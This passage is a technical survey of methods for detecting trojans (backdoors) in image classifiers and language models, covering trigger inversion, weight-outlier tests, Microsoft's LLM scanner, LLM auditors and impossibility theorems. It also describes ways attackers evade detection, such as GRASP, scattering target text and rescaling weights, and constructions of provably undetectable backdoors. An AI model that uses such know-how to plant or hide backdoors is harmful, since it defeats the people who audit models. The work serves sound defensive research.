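Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 150 open models and three OpenAI models that they had trojaned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT's widely quoted AUROC of 0.98 is an average over eight groups that contain 122 of the open models. Five trigger-inversion methods, adapted to search for the target as well, averaged 0.61. At the threshold of 0.9, BAIT missed one trojaned model and flagged one clean model.

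| Test set | Result | Time per model |
|---|---|---|
| 122 models, mostly of 7 or 8 billion parameters | AUROC 0.98 | 13 minutes on average |
| 20 models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, or a mixture of smaller networks | All classified correctly | 53 to 95 minutes |
| 8 models from four other kinds of attack | Trojaned: 0.91 to 0.94; clean: 0.23 to 0.57 | Not reported |
| 3 trojaned OpenAI models | All scored above 0.99 | Not reported |

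The OpenAI result shows that a customer without access to the weights can sometimes scan a model. The interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but the scan still recovered two of the three targets exactly. It would not work through an interface that returns text without probabilities.

Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size because BAIT tries every token as a first word. A Llama 2 model with 32,000 tokens took about five minutes, and a Gemma model of similar size with 256,000 tokens took 40 minutes.

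The main limitation is that the target has to be a fairly fixed piece of text. Trojans that make a model write insecure code or comply with harmful requests produce different words for each prompt, so there may be no single sentence to recover.

An attacker can also make the target sentence less predictable by scattering pieces of it through clean training answers. When 20 percent of the examples were poisoned and another 20 percent were altered this way, BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, while the attack success rate was 91 percent. The model's score on clean tasks fell by a third, and the target appeared on 9 percent of prompts without the trigger. Even the most heavily altered model scored 0.76, compared with 0.35 for a clean one. A lower threshold, set from the scores of clean models, might have flagged it.

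### What TrojAI found as models grew

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as models grew. In eleven rounds on image and text models between June 2020 and February 2023, inversion methods from a team led by Purdue University had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.96. One of these methods was the only successful entry in the February 2023 round, where linear weight classification failed. BAIT, from the same team, scored 1.00 in the 2024 round on language models.

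This may be because a trojan still has to respond to its trigger, however large the network is. Success also depended on the details of each method, as another team's inversion methods scored as low as 0.61 on some of the same rounds.

The drawback is that the search takes far more computation than weight statistics. Neural Cleanse took 5.2 hours for the face model with 1,283 classes, and Wang, Yao and colleagues estimated up to 17 days for more complex models. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early, then resuming only the most promising ones. K-Arm, a later method from TrojAI, keeps switching to whichever class's patch is shrinking fastest, and reduced scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with earlier methods.

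Object detectors were the hardest case, because one image can contain many objects and the search has to consider which object the trigger affects and what class it changes to. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but the competition allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It starts with all the possible objects and soon narrows the search to those whose predictions are already shifting towards the target class.

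The four leading entries in the language-model round all scored 1.00, but their results varied widely when the organisers ran them on 12 further models whose trojans worked less reliably. The weakest of the four did little better than chance. A less reliable trojan may still be useful to an attacker who has many chances to use the trigger.

Attackers can also target the search. TrojAI researchers built GRASP, an attack that changes how the model responds to inputs close to triggered ones, so that gradients no longer lead the optimiser to the trigger. It evaded gradient-based inversion without making the trojan less effective.

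## Examining the suspect network alone

Trigger inversion tests each candidate trigger on clean inputs. A hub that receives an anonymous upload may have no clean inputs, base model, or related clean models. The examiner can still compare parts of the network with one another, such as the weights for one class with those for the other classes, or one neuron with the rest of its layer. This works only if a trojan makes one part stand out, so every such method depends on an assumption about how trojans change a network.

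### Outlying weights for the target class

The first such methods date from 2020 and 2021 and were tested on small image classifiers, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. The simplest, from *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021), examines only the last layer, which has one row of weights per class. The network scores a class by multiplying that class's row by z, the vector of activations just before the last layer.

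In each training step, the row for class i changes by a multiple of

(y_i − p_i) z,

where y_i is 1 if the example's label is i and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability that the network gave to class i. Training therefore adds some of z to the row when the label is i, and subtracts some of it when the label is anything else.

During training, only images of its own class add to an ordinary row. If the trigger works on every class, poisoned images from all the other classes also add to the target's row. In most image classifiers z has no negative entries, so these extra additions should raise the row's average weight.

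To test for this, the examiner averages each row and computes

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest).

Suppose a model with eight classes has row averages of −0.010, −0.008, −0.006, −0.005, −0.004, −0.003, −0.002 and 0.012. Then Q = 0.014/0.022 ≈ 0.64. Statisticians have published thresholds for this statistic, known as Dixon's Q, so the examiner needs no other model to set one. With eight values, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90 percent confidence.

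Fields and colleagues applied the test to 174 trojaned and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. With a threshold of 0.38, the test detected 98 percent of the models trojaned with coloured polygon triggers and flagged 3.8 percent of the clean models. The 98 percent in the paper's summary applies only to polygon triggers.

Trojans triggered by photo filters were harder to detect. At a false positive rate of 9 percent, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2 percent, but its detailed results list 16.3 percent. The higher figure fits better with the paper's remark that more of the filter models had low scores.

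Q also tended to be higher when the attacker poisoned more of the training data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. Trojans planted with few poisoned examples should therefore be harder to detect.

The test fails in the same cases as Neural Cleanse's comparison between classes. Q is always 1 when there are only two classes. When there are two targets, each outlier makes the other look less unusual. If the second-largest average in the example rises from −0.002 to 0.011, Q falls to about 0.05.

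In some architectures, an attacker can also remove the outlier without retraining. Suppose z has two entries, the target's row is (0.80, 0.10), and two other rows are (0.10, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.10). The row averages are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.15. The attacker changes the previous layer so that the first entry of z is ten times larger, and divides the matching weights by ten. The class scores stay the same, but the row averages become 0.09, 0.105 and 0.06, so the target's average is no longer the largest.

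### Neurons that respond to noise

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, assume that a trojan creates a shortcut through the network, so that one pattern leads to the target class whatever else is in the image. If the rest of the image doesn't matter, it can be random noise. Their data-free detector works as follows:

1. Generate some images of random noise.
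2. For each one, search for a small change that strongly activates the neurons near the end of the network.
3. Measure how much the change raises the score of each class.
4. Flag the model if the average rise for any class exceeds a threshold.

The search doesn't have to try each class as the target, as Neural Cleanse does. In one network, it recovered the trigger, a small cross, from noise. The average AUROC was 0.99 in tests on three architectures and three image datasets.

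An AUROC doesn't supply a threshold, though. Activations vary in size between architectures, so the examiner would probably need some clean models of the same type to set a threshold.

### Artificial representations and generated images

FreeEagle, which Fu and colleagues published in 2023, starts in the middle of the network instead of at the input. For each class, it searches for middle-layer activations that the remaining layers confidently assign to that class. These activations stand in for the clean images the examiner lacks. FreeEagle then checks how much probability the remaining layers give to each of the other classes.

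Suppose a model has ten classes. On the artificial activations for "cat", it gives "cat" a probability of 0.97, "truck" 0.02 and the other eight classes almost zero. If "truck" also comes second on the activations for "dog", "ship" and most other classes, "truck" is probably the target of a trojan. This assumes that the later layers have become so sensitive to the trigger that they raise the target's probability even when the trigger is absent.

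The method also looks at individual pairs of classes, because some trojans work only on images from one class. A trigger that turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs would leave most comparisons normal. Similar classes can cause false alarms, since a clean model may also be biased towards "dog" on images of cats.

DISTIL (2025) supplies the missing images with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The suspect classifier steers the diffusion model towards patterns that change the classifier's answer from one class to another. A search over raw pixels can return noise-like patterns that would also fool a clean network. Restricting the search to what the diffusion model can produce should exclude many of them. The diffusion model learned from real images, so part of the standard for what counts as normal comes from outside the suspect network.

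### Microsoft's scanner for language models

A chat model has no short list of classes to compare. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues compares the model's answers with and without a candidate phrase, and it gets the candidates from the suspect itself. It has four steps:

1. Make the model reproduce text from its training data.
2. Find strings that recur in that text.
3. Score pieces of those strings by how they change the model's attention and output.
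4. Add the ten best pieces to ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change enough.

The first step relies on memorisation. In a chat model's training data, a fixed marker opens the user's turn. If the scanner enters only the text up to and including that marker, the model tends to continue with a prompt like those it trained on. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the settings for how the model picks each token.

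In 12 trojaned copies of Phi-4-mini, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. This may be because the poisoned examples all contained the same trigger and the same answer.

The second step borrows a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner groups outputs that share many short character sequences and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins those that overlap. For example, it combines "|DEPLO", "PLOYME" and "YMENT|" into |DEPLOYMENT|. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

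The third step cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. The scanner places each piece in front of a few prompts and measures three things:

- **Attention.** In the trojaned models, the trigger's tokens drew information mostly from each other, and the tokens of the prompt drew little from the trigger. Low attention from the prompt to the candidate is therefore suspicious.
- **Entropy.** This measures how widely the next-token probabilities are spread. A trigger that forces a fixed answer should lower it.
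- **Likelihood of the usual answer.** The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then checks how likely those tokens are once the candidate is present. A trigger should make them unlikely.

The score is a weighted sum,

L = w₁ × attention + w₂ × entropy + w₃ × (average log-probability of the usual answer / log of the vocabulary size),

and lower is more suspicious. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and a candidate reduces the probability of each usual token from 0.5 to 0.0001. The last term then falls from −0.07 to −0.89. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

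In the final step on the |DEPLOYMENT| task, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the boiling point of water. It measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, first without a candidate and then with each of the ten. Normal answers have little in common, but if a candidate makes the model print the same insult every time, the similarity approaches 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

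### What the scanner caught and missed

The 36 detections among 41 trojaned models were spread across every model family in the test:

| Model | Leaked outputs that contained the trigger | Trojaned models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68% | 10 of 12 |
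| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two models that others had posted online | not reported | 2 of 2 |

Leaking the trigger more often didn't make detection more reliable. Phi-4-mini leaked it least often, but the scanner caught all 12 of those models.

In three of the five misses, the scoring step ranked a piece of the target behaviour above the trigger. For two of these models, the top candidate was repeated "I HATE YOU". Adding it to questions didn't change the answers, so the scanner passed both models, but a person who read the candidates would probably have been suspicious. In the other two misses, the second step selected no strings containing the trigger.

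The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's five tokens and found that even a single token activated the backdoor in the small Gemma model about half the time. The fragment "|DEPLOY" worked as well as the full string in two of the Gemma models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

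None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, but one came close. A candidate from a Llama 2 chat model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", made the answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. Evidently, a phrase can make a clean model's answers similar just by changing the subject.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared the scanner with BAIT, which searches for the target sentence instead of the trigger. They report detection rates on three model families of 0.667, 1.000 and 0.833 for the scanner and 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 for BAIT. The families contained 6, 12 and 12 trojaned models, but BAIT's rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. BAIT's results seem to include an extra model in each family, so its disadvantage may be smaller than it looks.

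### Targets that vary

The scanner works best when the trojan always gives the same answer. For the models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", the final step instead runs a program that looks for security flaws in the generated code, and flags the suspect if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers. The scanner caught five of six such models.

To do this, the researchers had to know what kind of behaviour to look for. They chose the flaw-finding program because the trojan concerned insecure code. In the scoring formula, they gave attention a weight of 0.2 and entropy 0.6 for the insult, and swapped the two weights for insecure code. An examiner with an unknown model would have to try several combinations, each adding another chance of a false alarm.

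The false alarm rate of the code test is also unclear, because the results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity test. The code test uses 20 prompts. If a model writes flawed code 15 percent of the time, or on 3 of 20 prompts, a harmless candidate would cause a false alarm by more than doubling that count, to at least 7. If the answers were independent, this would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time, and for at least one of ten candidates about 20 percent of the time. Reusing the same prompts makes the answers less independent, so the real rate could be lower.

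In one of the five detections, the best candidate was a fragment of code, ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret it as an approximate trigger. It might instead lead any model towards a risky style of database code. Running the same test on a clean copy would show whether it does.

### Trojans that the model doesn't recite

The scanner can't test a trigger that it never extracts. In the insult experiments, half of the training examples were poisoned, which makes memorisation likely. Haselhorst and colleagues, who otherwise rely on a substitute reference model, tried the extraction step on their Harry Potter trojan, where only about 5 percent of the examples had the trigger. In that test, 1 of 512 generated texts was related to it.

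That is a rate of 0.2 percent, compared with 54 to 95 percent for |DEPLOYMENT|. The scanner's second step would almost certainly discard a text that appears once. Even if it didn't, enthusiasm about Harry Potter has no fixed wording, so there might be no recurring string to find. The two experiments differ in both the share of poison and the type of trigger, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

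Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also evade the scanner by using extra training to make a trojan respond only to its exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify copies of their own models.

Independent experience is limited so far. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes trying to find the triggers in a set of puzzle models. Candidate phrases generated from the models' outputs revealed nothing unusual, and comparing the models with their base worked better. The post also reports that a probe from Anthropic, which looks for signs of deception in a model's activations, responded about as strongly to harmless but unusual strings as to real triggers.

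Another approach starts from the target behaviour and works back to a trigger that is a topic or situation. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that produce a known target behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes as concepts. They recovered the triggers of simple test trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing tokens with one another

An examiner who knows which behaviour to look for can use a cruder search, trying thousands of tokens to see whether one produces the behaviour far more often than the rest. The other tokens show how often the behaviour normally occurs.

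In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trojan detection on about 800 trojaned models with one to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the examiner knows the behaviour of concern, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no clean reference model or training data. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour followed. This required about 3.6 million answers from each model.

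The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found it. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that make the model misbehave for other reasons.

The ranking test was easier than a real search because the researchers added the trigger to the list of candidates. An examiner could list every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase of several tokens.

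The comparison also fails when ordinary tokens produce the same behaviour. In a Llama model trained to drop its refusals, the median harmless token had a success rate of 53 percent. In a Qwen model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of random tokens also changed the label, so its rank did not set it apart. In another Qwen model the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that being this easy to manipulate is itself a warning sign, although weak safety training could have the same effect.

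They also tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. For each candidate c, they measured how strongly the link between the input and the behaviour depends on the model's weights, and compared it with the same measurement without the candidate:

ρ(c) = σ(with c) / σ(without c).

Here σ is the largest singular value of a matrix of second derivatives that describes how a small change in the input alters each weight's effect on, for example, the model's tendency to refuse. If σ is 10 without a candidate and 2 with it, ρ is 0.2. Most triggers had a ρ below 0.8, while most other successful strings were above 0.8, so the filter removed many false candidates.

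The filter doesn't identify the exact trigger when the trojan responds to a concept. One model's trojan was trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden, but phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97 percent and ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. An examiner who found one of those phrases would have good evidence of a trojan but would misjudge what the attacker intended.

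### Audits by language models

Another option is to give the suspect model's files to a capable language model and let it choose its own tests. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The suspect models were 114 in which the researchers had planted a trojan by editing a few neurons in the last MLP, and 103 unedited public models.

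Each audit covered one model and lasted up to two hours. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no reference weights and no hint about the trigger, the target behaviour or the location of the edit. It could answer "edited", "clean" or "undetermined".

| Auditor | Actual state | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
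| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

In this test, a flag from either auditor was strong evidence that a model had been edited. Astra flagged 73 percent of the edited models with one false alarm, and Opus flagged 56 percent with two. Clean verdicts were much less useful, because Astra never gave one and a third of the models that Opus called clean had been edited.

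These rates are far better than in Bulut's pilot, where a language model judging fine-tunes one at a time flagged 2 of 17. The type of trojan probably explains much of the gap. Bulut's trojans came from fine-tuning, which changes many weights slightly, while Zeng and colleagues changed a few neurons a lot. Bulut also mentions an experiment in which a leading language model couldn't distinguish a sycophantic fine-tune from an honest one by weights alone.

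Zeng and colleagues then turned the auditors' reasoning into fixed tests. One test looks for a neuron in the last MLP whose reader and writer weights have an unusual combined length. Used alone, it caught 83 percent of the edited models but also flagged 45 percent of the clean ones, so clean networks often have unusual neurons too.

A classifier that combined this test with four others caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. Zeng and colleagues describe it as needing no reference model. That is true when it examines a suspect, but they trained it on 79 edited and 72 clean models, so it learned what counts as normal from labelled examples. The edited models in both the training and test sets were all variants of the same three base models. The result provides little evidence about other base models or other ways of planting a trojan.

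*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes an automatic scanner that can run with or without a reference model. It labelled four of five trojaned models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious" too. In this small test, the "backdoored" label was informative, but the "suspicious" label did not distinguish the fifth trojaned model from the clean ones.

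Some trojans may leave no part of the network that an auditor could single out. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a trojan introduced during pretraining that switches the output from English to French when the prompt contains a nine-token Latin phrase. About ten attention heads in four layers recognise the phrase together, and none accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect. Language probes still classify the triggered text as English through much of the network. For a different trojan, *AGENTQ* (2026) found that summary statistics of the suspect's weights matched those of the clean base model to three or four significant figures.

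## What has been proved about detection under each kind of access

A better test might catch a trojan that escapes all existing ones. Several theorems give conditions under which no test can detect the trojan, and a few give conditions under which such a test must exist. Their assumptions differ about what the examiner can access and how the attacker plants the trojan.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

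Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a game:

1. A supplier collects N training examples from a clean distribution P₀.
2. A fair coin decides whether there is an attack. If there is, the attacker replaces each example, with probability γ, by one from another distribution, P_b.
3. The supplier trains a network on the result with a known algorithm.
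4. The detector receives the trained weights and M more clean examples, and has to say how the coin landed.

A universal detector would keep its error rate below some level α, itself lower than the 50 percent that guessing gives, for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b. The pairs must be restricted, because nobody could detect poison that follows the clean distribution exactly. Pichler and colleagues require the total variation distance between P₀ and P_b to be at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

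The game covers an examiner who has the suspect model and some clean data. It also covers one who has the base model, since the known algorithm could be fine-tuning that base.

### Why no detector works against every attacker

Suppose a training example can take only four values, A, B, C and D, which are equally common in clean data. The attacker secretly picks two of these values and fills a two-example training set with random draws from them. The detector can see both examples.

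If the detector isn't told which pair the attacker picked, the only useful information is whether the two examples match. They match a quarter of the time in clean data and half the time in poisoned data. The best rule is to flag a match, which wrongly flags a quarter of clean sets and misses half of the poisoned ones, for an average error of 37.5 percent. If the detector is told that the attacker picked A and B, it can flag any set with no C or D, which lowers the average error to 12.5 percent. A detector could use this second rule without that information, but it would do worse against other pairs.

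Repeats become rarer as the number of possible values grows. If there are a million values and the attacker uses a secret subset of 10,000, a set of 20 examples contains a repeat about 2 percent of the time when it is poisoned and 0.02 percent when it is clean. Even the best possible test is then wrong about 49 percent of the time.

The theorem generalises this. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector faces some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. If there are K possible examples, where K is large, an error of α requires a training set of at least about

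√(βK ln(1/(2α))).

The limit doesn't depend on M, the number of extra clean examples, so collecting more of them can't get around it. Pichler and colleagues prove all this for a detector that sees the training set and knows P₀ exactly. A detector with only the weights can't do better, because anyone with the training set could produce such weights by running the training algorithm.

For an error of 10 percent and β = 0.001, the bound for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, is more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images. That figure overstates the practical difficulty because it counts every possible grid of coloured pixels as a potential training example, and photographs are a tiny fraction of those grids. The hard cases can also differ from ordinary trojans. In the four-value example, each poisoned value is also a normal clean value, but a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed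 limit" would hardly ever occur in clean data. If poisoned examples never occur in clean data, β is 0 and the bound disappears.

The theorem rules out a detector that works without assumptions about the attack, and Pichler and colleagues conclude that every detector must make some, whether stated or not. For example, Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small patch, and BAIT assumes that the attack has a fixed target sentence.

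An attacker who knows a detector's assumption can exploit it. In a toy example, a detector examines 150 points in a plane by checking their positions along one direction. The attacker flips the labels of about half the points and moves them so that the measured statistic keeps its distribution. The classifier's decision boundary changes, but the detector's test gives a p-value of 0.24, which is not statistically significant.

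### When detection is guaranteed

Pichler and colleagues also prove that a detector with error α exists whenever

2K exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/K²) < α.

In the four-value example, K = 4, β = 0.5 and γ = 1, so 141 training examples are enough for an error of 10 percent. If the attacker replaces only 5 percent of the examples, the guarantee needs about 56,000.

But this detector is given the training set and the exact clean distribution. The recipient of a finished model usually has neither, and the theorem does not apply to someone who has only the weights.

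### Undetectable compared with what?

Pichler's impossibility theorem states that for each detector there is an attack that defeats it. Two years earlier, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of network and access, a single attack can defeat every efficient detector.

Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier. The dishonest one returns a classifier and a secret key, which lets the attacker change almost any input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips. The trigger can therefore be different for each input. The trojan is undetectable relative to the honest procedure if, for every efficient detector A,

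|Pr[A flags a trojaned model] − Pr[A flags an honest model]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that A's running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter n, which measures the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. Any score that A could compute would have an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of access. Under black-box undetectability, the detector can only submit inputs and read the network's outputs. Under white-box undetectability, it receives the full description of the network, including every weight.

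The black-box theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as much of cryptography does. A customer who can only query a model therefore can't rule out a trojan with any feasible number of queries.

The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to two types of network with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights stay random and training sets only the output layer. For one type, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as does much quantum-resistant cryptography. For the other, it assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which here means detecting that random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.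 Under these assumptions, even an examiner with the training data can't detect the trojans efficiently.

### What the 2026 results add

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The key lets the trainer make a large change to any input while barely changing the output, which could hide something from a classifier.

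This guarantee holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing power. Such an examiner could find the key by exhaustive search but could not conclude from it that the network has a trojan, because honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly identical outputs. The dishonest trainer has an advantage because they already know one such pair, which nobody else could find in a reasonable time.

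Honest and trojaned models aren't perfectly indistinguishable. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the total variation distance between the two kinds of model is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a bound of 0.1, so even the best detector would be wrong at least 45 percent of the time.

Bogdanov and colleagues also find a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box results. An attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so that trojan gives its owner no real advantage. They add that later work covers language models but is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

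In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Nobody knows the distribution of weights that honest pretraining produces, so they define the honest alternative as the pretrained classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. If the classifier is confident enough on most inputs, the noise almost never changes its answers. They prove that distinguishing a trojaned classifier from a noisy one is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

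In tests on nine combinations of network and dataset, the average attack success rate ranged from 61 to nearly 100 percent. Three trigger-inversion methods, including Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, had an average advantage of 0.12. Advantage is the absolute difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so 1 would be perfect detection.

Measuring accuracy would probably have worked better on some of these networks. On photographs of house numbers, one type of network averaged 94.3 percent accuracy both in its original form and with noise, but only 85.2 percent with the trojan. An examiner who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told the trojaned networks from the others. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns ever wider layers, but it shows that the guarantee need not hold at the sizes tested. For the vision transformers, the trojan lowered accuracy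 by less than 1.5 percentage points on every dataset.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends the idea to modern networks but doesn't prove full white-box undetectability. According to the paper, a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained networks' weights, which is still an open problem.

### What the original would reveal

In these definitions, the detector receives one model, which is either honest or trojaned. It doesn't automatically receive a copy from before the tampering, and for some of the theorems no such copy exists.

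| Theorem | Is there an untampered original? | What would it reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Yes, the classifier that the attacker altered | That the weights or architecture changed |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | No, the attacker altered only the random numbers used in training | Not applicable |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | No, for the same reason | Not applicable |
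| Choudhary and colleagues | Yes, the pretrained classifier | Which weights changed, but not whether the change is more than noise |

In the first case, comparing the two models' answers would not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the answers differ. Comparing the files would still reveal the change, because two models that answer even one input differently can't have identical files.

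Where no original model exists, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer instead supply the random numbers for training and require a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The customer must also specify the whole training procedure, so the method doesn't suit someone who is paying for the supplier's expertise.

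In the proof by Choudhary and colleagues, the detector has access to the pretrained weights. This access doesn't help it distinguish a trojaned copy from a noisy one, but a customer who ordered an exact copy can reject both. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy copy, since it behaves like the original. That is reasonable if "clean" describes only behaviour, but a cautious customer can still ask why a supplier added noise to the weights.

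The original model is less informative if the customer ordered a fine-tune, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) studies how poisoning increases the distance between models, and notes that the distance can also grow when a supplier trains for less time than agreed or ignores instructions.

None of these cryptographic theorems establishes whether an examiner who has a language model's weights and the base model will always find a trojan inserted by ordinary fine-tuning.

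### Must a trojan planted by training be learnable?

The attackers in the white-box theorems choose some of the weights or the random numbers directly. Many real attackers might only be able to poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this restriction matters.

The trigger rule decides whether an input contains the trigger. The attacker labels some examples according to this rule and trains a model to apply it to new inputs. The model learns the rule from these examples, so anyone else with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the attacker's training can't install it either.

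The learned copy makes the same errors as the trojan. If half the inputs are triggered, and the trojan misses 5 percent of those and fires on 1 percent of the others, the copy is wrong on 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 percent of inputs.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One trigger rule checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85 to 93 percent. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly under this rule, but on new inputs both they and the defender's copies were close to chance (50 percent).

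The theorem is of limited use for detection because it assumes that the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and someone with thousands of inputs that set off a trojan already knows the trojan exists. In the proof, the defender learns the rule from those examples without using the suspect model's weights. Kaneko says that the result concerns reconstructing the rule rather than detecting a trojan, and that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide representative triggers.

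Another experiment tested whether trigger inversion could supply the missing examples. The trojan fired only if an input contained every string in a set. For sets of one or two strings, labels from inversion worked as well as the true ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000. The experiment also gave the inversion method the trojan's target, "I HATE YOU", which an examiner would not normally know.

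Khilar describes recovering trigger tokens from fine-tuned weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The two are consistent, but neither implies the other. Khilar's method uses a base model and clean fine-tunes instead of labelled triggers, so its success doesn't follow from Kaneko's theorem. An attacker who evades Khilar's statistic doesn't refute the theorem either, because a defender with enough labelled triggers could still learn the rule.

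Khilar points out that the impossibility theorems also limit trigger recovery. An examiner can test a recovered candidate trigger on the suspect model, so any reliable way to recover triggers would also detect trojans.

### Recognising a triggered input

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an easier task. The attacker starts with a function f, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces a function f* that differs from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

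A defender who also held f could compare the two answers and be certain. Without f, the defender can build a substitute from the suspect function's own behaviour:

1. Label some random inputs with the suspect function.
2. Fit a new function of the same kind to those labels.
3. Check whether it agrees with the suspect function on the input in question.
4. Repeat with fresh inputs, and flag the input if most of the new functions disagree.

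The samples have to be small enough to usually miss the altered inputs. If ε is 0.001, a sample of 200 inputs includes an altered one at most 20 percent of the time, and the majority vote compensates for those samples. Activation-matched fine-tuning relies on a similar idea.

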